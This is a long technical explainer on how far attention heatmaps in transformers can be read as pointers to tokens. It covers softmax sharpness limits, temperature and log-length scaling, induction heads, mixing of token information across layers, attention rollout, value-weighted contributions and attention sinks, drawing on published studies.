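If every weight shrinks as the text grows, so does the effect of any one position. This is the reason for Hahn's lemma, mentioned earlier, that changing one symbol before the end of a text of length $n$ moves the final state of a soft-attention model by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$.

To see why, suppose the scores never differ by more than $\delta$. Then no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. In the first layer, every other position gives the changed symbol at most this weight, so the states at those positions move by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. The state at the changed position itself may move a lot. In the next layer, a head averages the many small changes with weights that sum to 1, so their combined effect is still at most proportional to $1/n$. The one large change again gets a weight of at most $e^{\delta}/n$. Each further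 layer can multiply the total by a constant, but the number of layers is fixed, so the change at the other positions remains at most proportional to $1/n$.

A recurrent network has no such limit. Hahn points out that when a recurrent network computes parity, flipping one bit flips the final state, however long the string is. Changing one symbol can also change an average-hard transformer's output by a fixed amount.

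Soft attention can still be useful for such tasks, but the lemma makes the parts of a model hard to combine. If one part's outputs differ by only $1/n$ and the next part requires a clear 0 or 1, the next part can't use them. Yang and colleagues list four assumptions behind the lemma, and researchers have found a way around each.

| Assumption | Way around it |
|---|---|
| Attention uses an ordinary softmax | Divide the scores by a temperature that falls as the text gets longer |
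| The number and values of the parameters don't depend on length | Round off small errors between layers, using a network that grows with length |
| Operations at a single position can't magnify small differences without limit | Use layer normalisation, which can |
| The numbers that encode positions stay within fixed bounds | Let them grow with length, as in table lookup |

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. It turns $(1/n, -1/n)$ into $(1, -1)$, and $(-1/n, 1/n)$ into $(-1, 1)$, so the difference between the entries no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. To avoid division by zero, practical versions add a small constant before dividing, and this limits how much they can magnify differences.

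### How low the temperature must be

Dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ turns a gap of $g$ into a gap of $g/\tau$. From the weight formula, the total weight on the wrong positions is at most about $n e^{-g/\tau}$, so $g/\tau$ has to be somewhat larger than $\ln n$ to keep that weight small. A temperature slightly below $g/\ln n$ is therefore enough in a single layer.

With several layers, lowering the temperature also has a cost. The states that enter a layer already contain small errors from the layer before, and these errors affect the scores. Dividing by a low temperature magnifies them along with the gap. Yang and colleagues bound both effects and prove that a soft-attention model can imitate any average-hard model if its temperature satisfies

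$$\frac{1}{\tau} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{g}\,\log\frac{n\,x}{g}\right),$$

where $g$ is now the smallest gap in any head on any input of length $n$, and $x$ is the largest number in the model's input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). The remaining error can be as small as any chosen power of $1/n$. There is always some positive gap, because there are only finitely many inputs of each length. If the gap and $x$ stay constant as texts get longer, $1/\tau$ needs to grow only like $\log n$. If the gap shrinks like $1/n$, it has to grow like $n\log n$. The constant hidden by the $O$ grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the theorem gives the rate of growth but not a temperature that one could use in a particular model.

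Small gaps arise when a model breaks ties by position, for example by adding $j/2n$ to the score of position $j$ so that the latest match scores highest. With 1,000 positions, the scores of two neighbouring matches differ by only 0.0005, and softmax gives them almost the same weight. The construction by Yang and colleagues in effect multiplies the scores by $6n$, which is 6,000 here. Neighbouring matches then differ by 3, and the latest one gets about 95% of the weight even if every earlier position matches too.

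If the head is fetching a yes or a no, stored as 1 or 0, a weight of 95% is more than enough. The feed-forward layer after it can turn anything below 1/4 into 0 and anything above 3/4 into 1, so no error reaches the next layer. By the formula for the gap, a weight of 3/4 requires a gap of 8.0 with 1,000 positions and 12.6 with 100,000. This correction only works when the payload has a limited set of values that the network can tell apart.

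### Does training sharpen attention?

These results show what a designer could build. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that training pushes ordinary models in the same direction. The researchers examined 104 versions of T5, a transformer with 220 million parameters, saved at different stages of its training. The norm of the parameters (their overall size, treating them all as one long vector) grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The direction of that vector stabilized, so late in training the parameters were mostly growing rather than changing relative to one another.

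Such growth sharpens attention. If every parameter doubles and the input to a head stays the same size, the head's queries and keys both double, so its scores and the gaps between them become four times as large. Tied scores stay tied, so if the parameters keep growing in this way without limit, softmax approaches average-hard attention, which is why researchers also call it saturated attention. Merrill and colleagues prove that the whole network approaches its saturated version if all parameters grow at the same rate, up to a constant factor.

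To test how close real models are to this limit, they multiplied all of a model's parameters by 1,000 and compared its internal states before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, and 0.65 for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa reached 0.94 one layer earlier. BERT's similarity was lower. Models with random parameters mostly scored about 0.

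They also trained small language models, which reached a similarity of 1.00, and counted how many positions each head attended to after saturation. Most heads attended either to about one position or to about 41. The second group averaged over everything, since 41 is the average number of visible positions in their test. So even in almost fully saturated models, only some heads select a position.

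This is reasonable evidence that training favours saturation, but less direct evidence about attention weights. The similarity scores compare the states of the whole network, which could be similar even if some heads attended differently. The count of attended positions comes from the saturated copies of small models. Strong weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, can also prevent parameter growth, although Merrill and colleagues still found growth at standard settings. They rely on these findings in their paper on threshold circuits when they treat average-hard attention as a better model of practical transformers than unique-hard attention.

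### What happens on longer inputs

Training can increase the gap, but people may later use the trained model on longer texts. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention must eventually lose its sharpness as the text grows, if the transformer has a finite vocabulary, continuous components and ordinary softmax attention over the whole text. The scores then stay within fixed bounds whatever the length, so every weight must shrink towards zero as positions are added. Position numbers that grow without limit would break the theorem's assumptions, as they do for Hahn's lemma.

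How soon this happens depends on the spread of the scores. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two open language models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread across heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. By the weight formula, a head with a spread of 5.69 that reads from 4,000 positions can give at most 7% of its weight to any one position. Such a head can't point to a single token at that length, even if its heatmap looks sharp on a short sentence.

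But individual heads can differ greatly from these averages. The widest spread in the smaller model was 14.78, which would allow a weight of more than 99% at the same length. In the larger model it was 32.74, and the formula's limit for such a head stays above one half until the text has more than 100 trillion tokens. The theorem therefore places no practical limit on the heads with the widest spreads. A wide spread allows sharp attention but doesn't guarantee it, because several positions may share the top score.

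In a controlled test, a model with one attention head was trained on sets of at most 16 items to find the largest item and report one of its features. The model was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and its attention spread out as the sets grew. Larger sets also required the head to make finer distinctions, which may explain some of the decline. The items came from the same distribution at every size, so the largest items were closer in value in larger sets.

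Veličković and colleagues then lowered the temperature whenever the weights were too spread out, without retraining the model. This raised accuracy only a little, to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. They did not lower the temperature to zero, which would be hard attention, because the head sometimes gives its highest score to the wrong item. Soft attention still gives the right item some weight in that case, while hard attention gives it none.

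*SSA* (2025) reports a related failure in the opposite direction, in which softmax can collapse onto a single token, whether or not it is relevant to the task, when the input contains numbers of large magnitude. A large number produces a large score, and softmax magnifies the difference between that score and the others. In both cases, sharper weights would make the heatmap look more like a pointer without making it point to the right token.

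### Scaling the scores with length

Since the required gap grows with $\log n$, one remedy is to multiply the scores by $\log n$. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, did this for the task of deciding whether a string begins with 1, which requires finding a single symbol. If the first position scores 1 above the rest before scaling, its weight afterwards is $n/(2n-1)$. This is always more than half, so the first position outweighs all the others combined. In machine translation, the scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

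Nakanishi uses the same idea with an adjustable strength $s$ for each head, so that the scores are multiplied by $s\ln n$. The top weight becomes

$$a_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-sg}} .$$

As the text grows, this approaches 1 if $g$ is larger than $1/s$ and 0 if $g$ is smaller. With $s = 0.43$, the threshold gap is about 2.3. A head can therefore still spread its attention when the scores are close, which matters because many useful heads compute averages.

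An experiment also supports the logarithm. Nakanishi gave a language model with 162 million parameters a separate learnable multiplier for each text length up to 1,024 tokens. After training, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. This suggests that logarithmic scaling helps even at the text lengths used in training.

Models with the scaling also predicted text better at lengths up to about ten times those in training, where the standard model's loss rose noticeably. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness, because Nakanishi also changed a setting in the models' position scheme by a factor of 50 for these tests, without further training. The change made the standard model worse even on short texts, so part of the advantage may be that the change harmed the scaled models less. Retrieval tests give more direct evidence, because the scaled models gave significantly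 more attention to the tokens containing the information they had to find.

### Sharp selection with few bits

Large scores and fine distinctions require precise numbers, but practical models often store theirs in 16 bits or fewer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that soft attention can still select sharply at low precision. In earlier constructions, the gap between scores shrank like a power of the text length, so the parameters would have had to be unrealistically large. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by changing how the model stores addresses.

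They spread a position's binary digits over many entries of the vector, each of which is −1, 0 or 1, instead of encoding the position as one precise number. For example, the address 101 becomes $(1, -1, 1)$. A query for this address has a dot product of 3 with a key that has the same address, and 1 with a key that has one wrong digit. Dot products of such vectors are always whole numbers, so different scores are at least $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ apart after the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A million positions need 20 digits, so with $d_k = 20$ the minimum gap is about 0.22.

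Multiplying the query and key matrices by $c$ multiplies this gap by $c^2$. The total difference between soft and average-hard weights is at most $2ne^{-g}$, so for a million positions, a $c$ of about 8.4 would keep the error in each entry of the head's output below 1/4. A feed-forward layer then restores every entry to −1, 0 or 1. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, a common 16-bit format is precise enough for their constructions in contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. However, the depth and width of the network have to grow with the logarithm of the context length.

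Their heads also come close to acting as pointers when several positions tie for the top score. The tied positions always hold the same value, so the head could pick any one of them and return the same result. But finding the latest match takes a binary search over many layers, so no single head selects it from all the candidates at once.

Like the other constructions, this one doesn't show what a model will learn in training. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles. Models with six layers did badly on the longest solutions, of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This fits their theory that long contexts need larger models rather than more precise ones. But the results are about accuracy, so they don't show whether the trained heads selected positions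 the way the constructed ones do.

Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, subtracts a threshold from all the scores and sets any negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the remaining weights sum to 1. For the table-lookup scores 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, the threshold is 8, and position 3 gets all the weight, compared with 56% under softmax. A gap of 1 between the highest and second-highest scores is always enough to give one position all the weight, however many positions there are. Veličković and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to attention of this kind, but that such alternatives have been less successful in large models than the standard transformer.

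## Does the attended position hold the information of the token written there?

A heatmap can mislead even when a head puts 99% of its weight on one position. The heatmap shows the input word at that position, but the head reads the position's current state. From the second layer on, that state also contains information that earlier heads have moved there. Jain and Wallace attributed the low correlations in their LSTM classifiers to the same kind of mixing.

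### How an induction head finds the next word

Induction heads are a well-studied example. Elhage and colleagues found them in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. After a sequence like "A B ... A", an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Suppose the text so far is "Harry Potter and Harry", with each word as one token. The model arrives at "Potter" in three steps:

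1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The state at "Potter" now contains its own identity and a tag for "Harry".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Harry" computes its query from that token's identity. It computes the keys from the tags, so the query matches the position that has "Harry" as its tag.
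3. The head's value-output pathway takes the attended position's own identity and raises the probability that the next word is "Potter".

| Position | Token | Tag from the first layer | Match with the query "Harry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harry | none | no |
| 2 | Potter | Harry | yes |
| 3 | and | Potter | no |
| 4 | Harry | and | no |

The tag at position 2 is the address, the query is the pointer, and "Potter" is the payload. A heatmap of the induction head would correctly show which word it fetched, but not that it attended there because of the word at position 1. The head would still attend to position 2 if that position held "Styles", but the match would disappear if position 1 held "Beatrix", even with "Potter" still in place. A model with one attention layer can't do this, because it has no earlier head to write the tag.

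The previous-token head's heatmap is no more helpful. It shows that the head always attends one step back, but not that a later head depends on the result. Elhage and colleagues call induction heads an "object lesson" in how attention patterns can both inform and mislead. They add that gradients may miss the first "Harry" too. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change in the key barely changes the weight, so the gradient for the first "Harry" is close to zero.

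In their models, the heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, so they weren't relying on which words usually go together. According to a later correction, two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so real tags can cover more than one word.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced how much the models' predictions improved with more preceding text. They also present evidence that induction heads account for most of this improvement in large models, but describe that evidence as correlational. *Induction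 Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later removed the 1% or 3% of heads that matched patterns most strongly in larger, widely used models. It concluded that these heads are essential for learning from examples in a prompt, and that their matching is "fuzzy" rather than exact.

### How much of the original token remains

The previous-token head adds only one tag to each state, but a model with many layers and heads adds much more. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of the original token remains in a 12-layer version of BERT, using 408 short passages.

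They first tried to recover each token from the state at its position. A learned linear map, followed by a search for the closest token in the same passage, found the right token for 93% of last-layer states. The passages averaged 58 tokens, so this is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. Without the learned map, states stayed close to their own input tokens only up to about layer 4. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) also compared states with input tokens directly and found that states can't be interpreted this way from layer 8 on.

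Brunner and colleagues then estimated how much each input token contributes to a state. If $x_i$ is the input vector at position $i$ and $e_j$ is the state at position $j$ after some layer, the contribution is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert} .$$

This is the share of the state's total sensitivity to small input changes that belongs to token $i$.

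| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | States to which another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An equal share among 58 tokens would be 1.7%, so even after the last layer a typical state is about six times as sensitive to its own token as to an average one. But almost 90% of its sensitivity is to other tokens, mostly close neighbours. Sensitivity isn't the same as information, so a token may account for a small share of a state's sensitivity and still be easy to recover from it. When a head in a late layer points to "bank", it may therefore be retrieving information about the word itself or about its neighbours, and the weight is the same in both cases.

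BERT reads text in both directions, so these percentages may not apply to current language models, where a position can draw only on earlier ones. For these models, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same state at the last position. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. Every position is the last one of the text up to that point, so its state in principle identifies everything before it.

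This result is limited. The paper's method for recovering a prompt uses the states at all positions, and recovery from a single state is left to future work. Two states can also differ by an amount too small for any later head to use. If every state in principle identifies the whole preceding text, then showing that a position "contains" some fact is not enough to meet the second condition for a pointer, which requires the fact to be there in a form that the head can use.

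Some evidence suggests that the usable capacity of states is limited. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of states, a measure of how varied they are. In each layer, entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens until it levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. The paper takes this to mean that each layer can hold only so much context and that the model discards or distorts the rest.

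How far information spreads depends on where the heads attend, not just on the number of layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the states. The change affected them much more when the researchers removed the special token at the start of the text, which normally attracts a lot of attention.

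### Tracing mixed states with attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which traces mixed states back to the input words by multiplying attention weights across layers. Let $X_l$ be the matrix of states entering layer $l$, with one row per position, and let $W_l$ be the layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. They start from

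$$X_{l+1} = X_l + W_l X_l = (I + W_l)\,X_l ,$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream. Halving the matrix makes every row sum to 1, and multiplying across $L$ layers gives the rollout $R$:

$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I , \qquad R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1 .$$

The weak point is the term $W_l X_l$, which treats every head as if it copied the attended states unchanged. A real head adds $W_l X_l M$, where $M$ combines its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues show that when a head passes on what the head before it moved, their attention patterns multiply and so do their value-output matrices, but rollout keeps only the product of the attention patterns.

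The induction head shows what can go wrong. Suppose that in "Harry Potter and Harry", every position in the first layer attends only to the one before it (the first attends to itself), and position 4 in the second layer attends only to position 2. After the first layer, rollout treats position 2 as half "Harry" and half "Potter", and position 4 as half "and" and half "Harry". At the second layer, rollout averages these two mixtures for position 4.

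| Token | Rollout's share at position 4 | What reaches position 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harry (position 1) | 0.25 | Nothing |
| Potter | 0.25 | Its identity, through the induction head |
| and | 0.25 | A tag, through the previous-token head |
| Harry (position 4) | 0.25 | Its own identity, there from the start |

Rollout gives all four tokens the same share, although the head has copied only "Potter". The first "Harry" mattered because the match depended on it, but its tag affected only the key and did not pass through the value-output pathway. Rollout still counts it as information that moved to position 4.

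Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the words by how much blanking out each one changed the prediction. At the final layer, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.71 with rollout and only 0.29 with raw attention. On a sentiment model adapted from BERT, where they used gradients instead of blanking out words, rollout was hardly better than raw attention, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.09. They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions, and they expect it to favour early tokens in models where tokens can't attend to later ones, which includes most current language models.

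*DePass* (2025) splits each hidden state into parts, one for each input token, and carries these parts through the model so that they add up to the final output. This is a better basis for measuring how much came from each word. But even a perfect account of what the heads moved to position 4 would leave out the first "Harry", since it affected only which position the heads attended to.

### Information stored at the end of a word or sentence

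The induction head fetches the word that a heatmap would highlight, but other heads fetch information that the highlighted token doesn't have on its own. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found induction heads that attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. These heads are responsible for tasks such as translating single words, while heads that copy token by token are needed for copying nonsense exactly. Removing the token-by-token heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied.

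The last token can only serve this purpose if information about the earlier pieces has reached it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested whether the middle pieces pass on information about the first. It corrupted the states at the middle positions but kept the tokens there the same, so any damage had to come from losing information those positions had picked up elsewhere. The paper's measure of how fully the last position represents the word fell by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. In longer words, corrupting all the middle positions at once did more damage than the sum of their separate effects (1.6 times as much for five-token words). Each position partly makes up for the loss of another, so testing them one at a time underestimates how much information they carry.

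Models can also store information about a phrase at the punctuation after it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia-2.8b on short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Several important heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about that person.

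Tigges and colleagues tested what the comma contributed by fixing the attention weights and replacing value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They then measured how far the model's preference for the correct word fell.

| Replaced values | Change in the preference for the correct word |
|---|---|
| Phrase and comma | −75% |
| Phrase only | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

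The comma mattered as much as the words before it. In a version with full stops, the full stops mattered more when more irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. Replacing the full stops' values had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase.

The result also holds for real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained commas and that the model classified correctly, then removed the component of the model's states that distinguishes positive from negative sentiment. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Removing random components had almost no effect. This is good causal evidence that the model stores sentiment at commas and uses it from there.

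*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in several families of models. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's states. It did best with punctuation and words like "the", and worst with nouns. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers also deleted punctuation and words like "the" from test questions, and accuracy usually fell. With Llama 3 8B, deleting punctuation lowered accuracy from 0.388 to 0.359 on a long-text test. But text without punctuation is also harder to read and unlike most training data, so the drop is weak evidence that punctuation tokens store information about the preceding text.

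Models seem to vary in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. It zeroed the states at full stops and question marks, and separately zeroed the states at all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma. The question-mark results are less surprising than they sound, because the example prompt ends with the question mark and a language model normally produces its answer from the last position.

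Their swaps at the first full stop are more informative. They replaced the state of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with that of the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben is purple. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that followed the swapped-in sentence jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had hardly any effect in Gemma. So one can't assume that a comma or full stop with a large weight holds a summary in every model, or in every layer of one model.

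It would be more accurate to label a heatmap column "the state at position 12 entering layer 9" than to label it with the word at position 12. A large weight still supports the claim that the head drew mainly on this state when it formed its weighted sum. In the party stories, the attention pattern alone shows that a head read the state at the comma. Finding out that this state contained someone's dislike of parties took an experiment that changed what was stored there.

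## Can a large attention weight carry little information, or count against the attended token?

The heads that attended to commas in the party stories got useful information from them, but other heads put most of their weight on a full stop or the first token of the text and get almost none. The attention weight is only one of two factors in what a position adds to a head's output. The other factor can be close to zero or push the prediction away from the attended word.

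### Weight times value

Let $f_j$ be the value vector at position $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix. With attention weight $a_{ij}$, position $j$ contributes $a_{ij} f_j$ to what the head adds at reading position $i$. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed value of length 0.05, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a transformed value of length 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.045 and 0.2. A heatmap of the weights would highlight the first position, even though the second position's contribution is more than four times as long.

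Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. BERT's input contains markers that aren't words, one at the start and one after each paragraph. Earlier work had found that these markers, commas and full stops get very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same, but the contributions of these tokens were generally small because their transformed values were short.

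The heads that gave a paragraph marker the most weight tended to have the shortest values for it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and value length. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Within a head, value lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, so for most pairs of ordinary words, a much larger weight means a larger contribution. The exceptions are very common words, which had shorter values than rare ones although their weights were hardly different.

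These measurements also help explain why changing the attention weights on BERT's paragraph markers barely affected its predictions, as Clark and colleagues found in 2019. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a marker when the head's function doesn't apply to the text. If the marker's value is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

Kobayashi and colleagues also revisited the idea that attention in translation shows which words match. In a German-to-English transformer, the source word with the largest contribution agreed better with reference alignments than the one with the largest weight. The right match also depended on the layer. When the model had just received "a" and was about to produce "student", early layers focused on "ein" and later ones on "Schüler". An early-layer heatmap would therefore look wrong to a reader who expected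 it to match the word being produced.

Length is still an incomplete measure. Contributions of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally long, but they cancel. A long contribution may also point in a direction that no later layer uses.

### Somewhere to put the weight

Attention sinks are positions that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other common language models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* found that, for a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B was on the marker at the start of the text.

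The name "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who wanted language models to run on text of unlimited length. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so memory use grows with the text. An easy way to save memory is to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a long book and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

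| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The book's opening words could hardly matter so much to a prediction thousands of words later, and four line breaks in their place worked nearly as well. So the model depended on having tokens at the start, whatever they were. Falcon-7B depended on them less. In a similar test, its perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 without the first tokens.

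Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't give every position a weight of zero, even when there is no matching token. Spreading the weight over ordinary words would add irrelevant information to the residual stream. The first token is a convenient place to put it because every later position can attend to it. Attention to the first token then works much like a null pointer in a program, which indicates that there is nothing to fetch.

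For this to work, the sink's value has to be small. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) found this in LLaMA2-7B-chat. Whatever the text, most heads from layer 3 on had two sinks near its beginning, with value vectors whose lengths were close to zero. The first sink was the starting token, and the second was often the first full stop or line break. So a large weight on a full stop doesn't show whether the full stop holds a summary of the sentence before it, as in some of the models that Chauhan and colleagues tested, or almost nothing for the head that attends to it.

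The same researchers used their finding to choose which stored tokens a model could discard. In each of four comparisons, ranking tokens by attention multiplied by the length of the value vector gave better results than ranking by attention alone on at least 12 of 16 long-text tasks. But this measure ranks sinks among the least important tokens, and discarding them would ruin the model's output, so the researchers always kept the first few tokens.

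An example shows why the exception is necessary. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, and the other positions share the remaining 0.1. If we delete the sink, softmax rescales the other weights to sum to 1, so each becomes ten times as large. The head, which was adding almost nothing, now adds ten times as much unwanted output. Replacing the sink's value with zero would change nothing, because it is already zero. The sink therefore matters a great deal to the model because it keeps the other weights small, not because it supplies information. Any test that deletes a position and lets the other weights rescale, as Serrano and Smith's did, mixes the effect of losing that position's information with the effect of increasing the other weights.

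### Heads that are idle most of the time

A head may attend mostly to a sink on one kind of text and contribute to the model's predictions on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes such a head in Llama 2-7B. On Wikipedia articles, the head attended almost entirely to the first token, but on computer code it spread its attention over the text. Setting its output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but made little difference on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that the sink pattern marks an idle head, since the comparison uses the same head in both cases.

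*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest. Attention to the marker indicates that the previous token is not an apostrophe, but the head did not get this information from the marker. The end marker attending to itself in the palindrome model is a similar case.

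### Do models need attention sinks?

Guo, Pai and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language to study how sinks arise during training. After most letters, the next letter depends only on the current one, so the feed-forward layer can predict it without attention. After any of three trigger letters, the model has to use attention to copy the letter before the trigger. The trained head attended to the previous letter at triggers and otherwise to the starting token, whose value vector was small.

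They explain this as two changes that reinforce each other. When the feed-forward layer already predicts the next letter well, anything the head adds worsens the prediction, so training shifts attention weight towards the position whose value does the least harm. Once that position gets most of the weight, its value causes most of the remaining harm, so training shrinks the value. The smaller value does less harm, so training shifts even more weight to that position. In a simplified version of the model, they prove that the attention score of a starting token with a small constant value grows with the logarithm of training time.

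OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published versions from throughout its training, changed in a similar way as it trained. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stops rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1, and the value vectors of these tokens became much shorter than those of other tokens. The researchers measured this on one short text about summer and winter, so we know that the predicted pattern occurs in a large model but not how general it is.

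Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, goes further and proves that these models need an attention sink to solve one task. Each input contains a starting token, one trigger token, and other tokens with random content. The model has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the starting token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

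Suppose that at one of these other positions the head gave a fixed share of its weight to a token with content. Since the output has to be zero, the value-output pathway would have to reduce that content to almost nothing, but it can't do that and also pass the content on at the trigger. The proof also rules out several contributions cancelling each other. Therefore, as the model's error approaches zero, nearly all the weight must go to the starting token at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that this must happen at one or more positions in at least one layer.

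The task doesn't require a sink if the weights can sum to less than 1. Ran-Milo shows this with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't fix the sum of the weights. This attention solves the task perfectly with no weight on the starting token. Guo, Pai and colleagues also found no sinks when they trained their small model with ReLU attention. These results strongly support Xiao and colleagues' explanation, at least for heads that must sometimes output nothing. However, Ran-Milo's theorems cover only attention-only models, and a head's output in a real transformer only has to be small enough to do no damage.

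Xiao and colleagues tried a remedy of their own. They trained a small model with a softmax that has an extra 1 in the denominator, which is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose key and value are zero. A head can then output almost nothing by making all its scores very negative. Yet the model still relied on its first tokens, and without them its perplexity was over 29,000. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text needed only that token. Perhaps the imaginary token was less effective because its score is fixed at zero, so the head has to push every other score below that. The experiment shows that models may keep using sinks even when they have another way to do nothing.

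Another account of sinks concerns the whole model rather than one head. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, so in a deep model on a long text the states could become too similar to be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that sinks prevent this by taking weight away from the other positions. The argument relies on an upper limit on how strongly one token can affect a later state. Like attention rollout, this limit depends on products of attention weights across layers, and it leaves out a token's effect on where other positions attend.

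If the argument is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks, and the paper reports that they do. In the Gemma 7B experiment, the effect of changing a word spread much further after the researchers removed the starting marker, which also fits the argument. But larger models could have stronger sinks because more of their heads are specialised and idle on a given text. The two accounts are compatible, since every idle head also reduces mixing. It is less clear whether training produces sinks because they reduce mixing or whether the reduced mixing is a useful side effect.

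### How the first token gets its weight

Researchers also disagree about the internal cause of the sink. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's state vector suddenly becomes very long around layer 2, and attention to that token jumps in the same layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) takes this to mean that the long state triggers the sink. The shared timing is weak evidence on its own, but Guo, Pai and colleagues had already tested the connection in a small model. When they zeroed the layer that made the state long, the attention scores and the length of the value vector in the next layer returned to normal.

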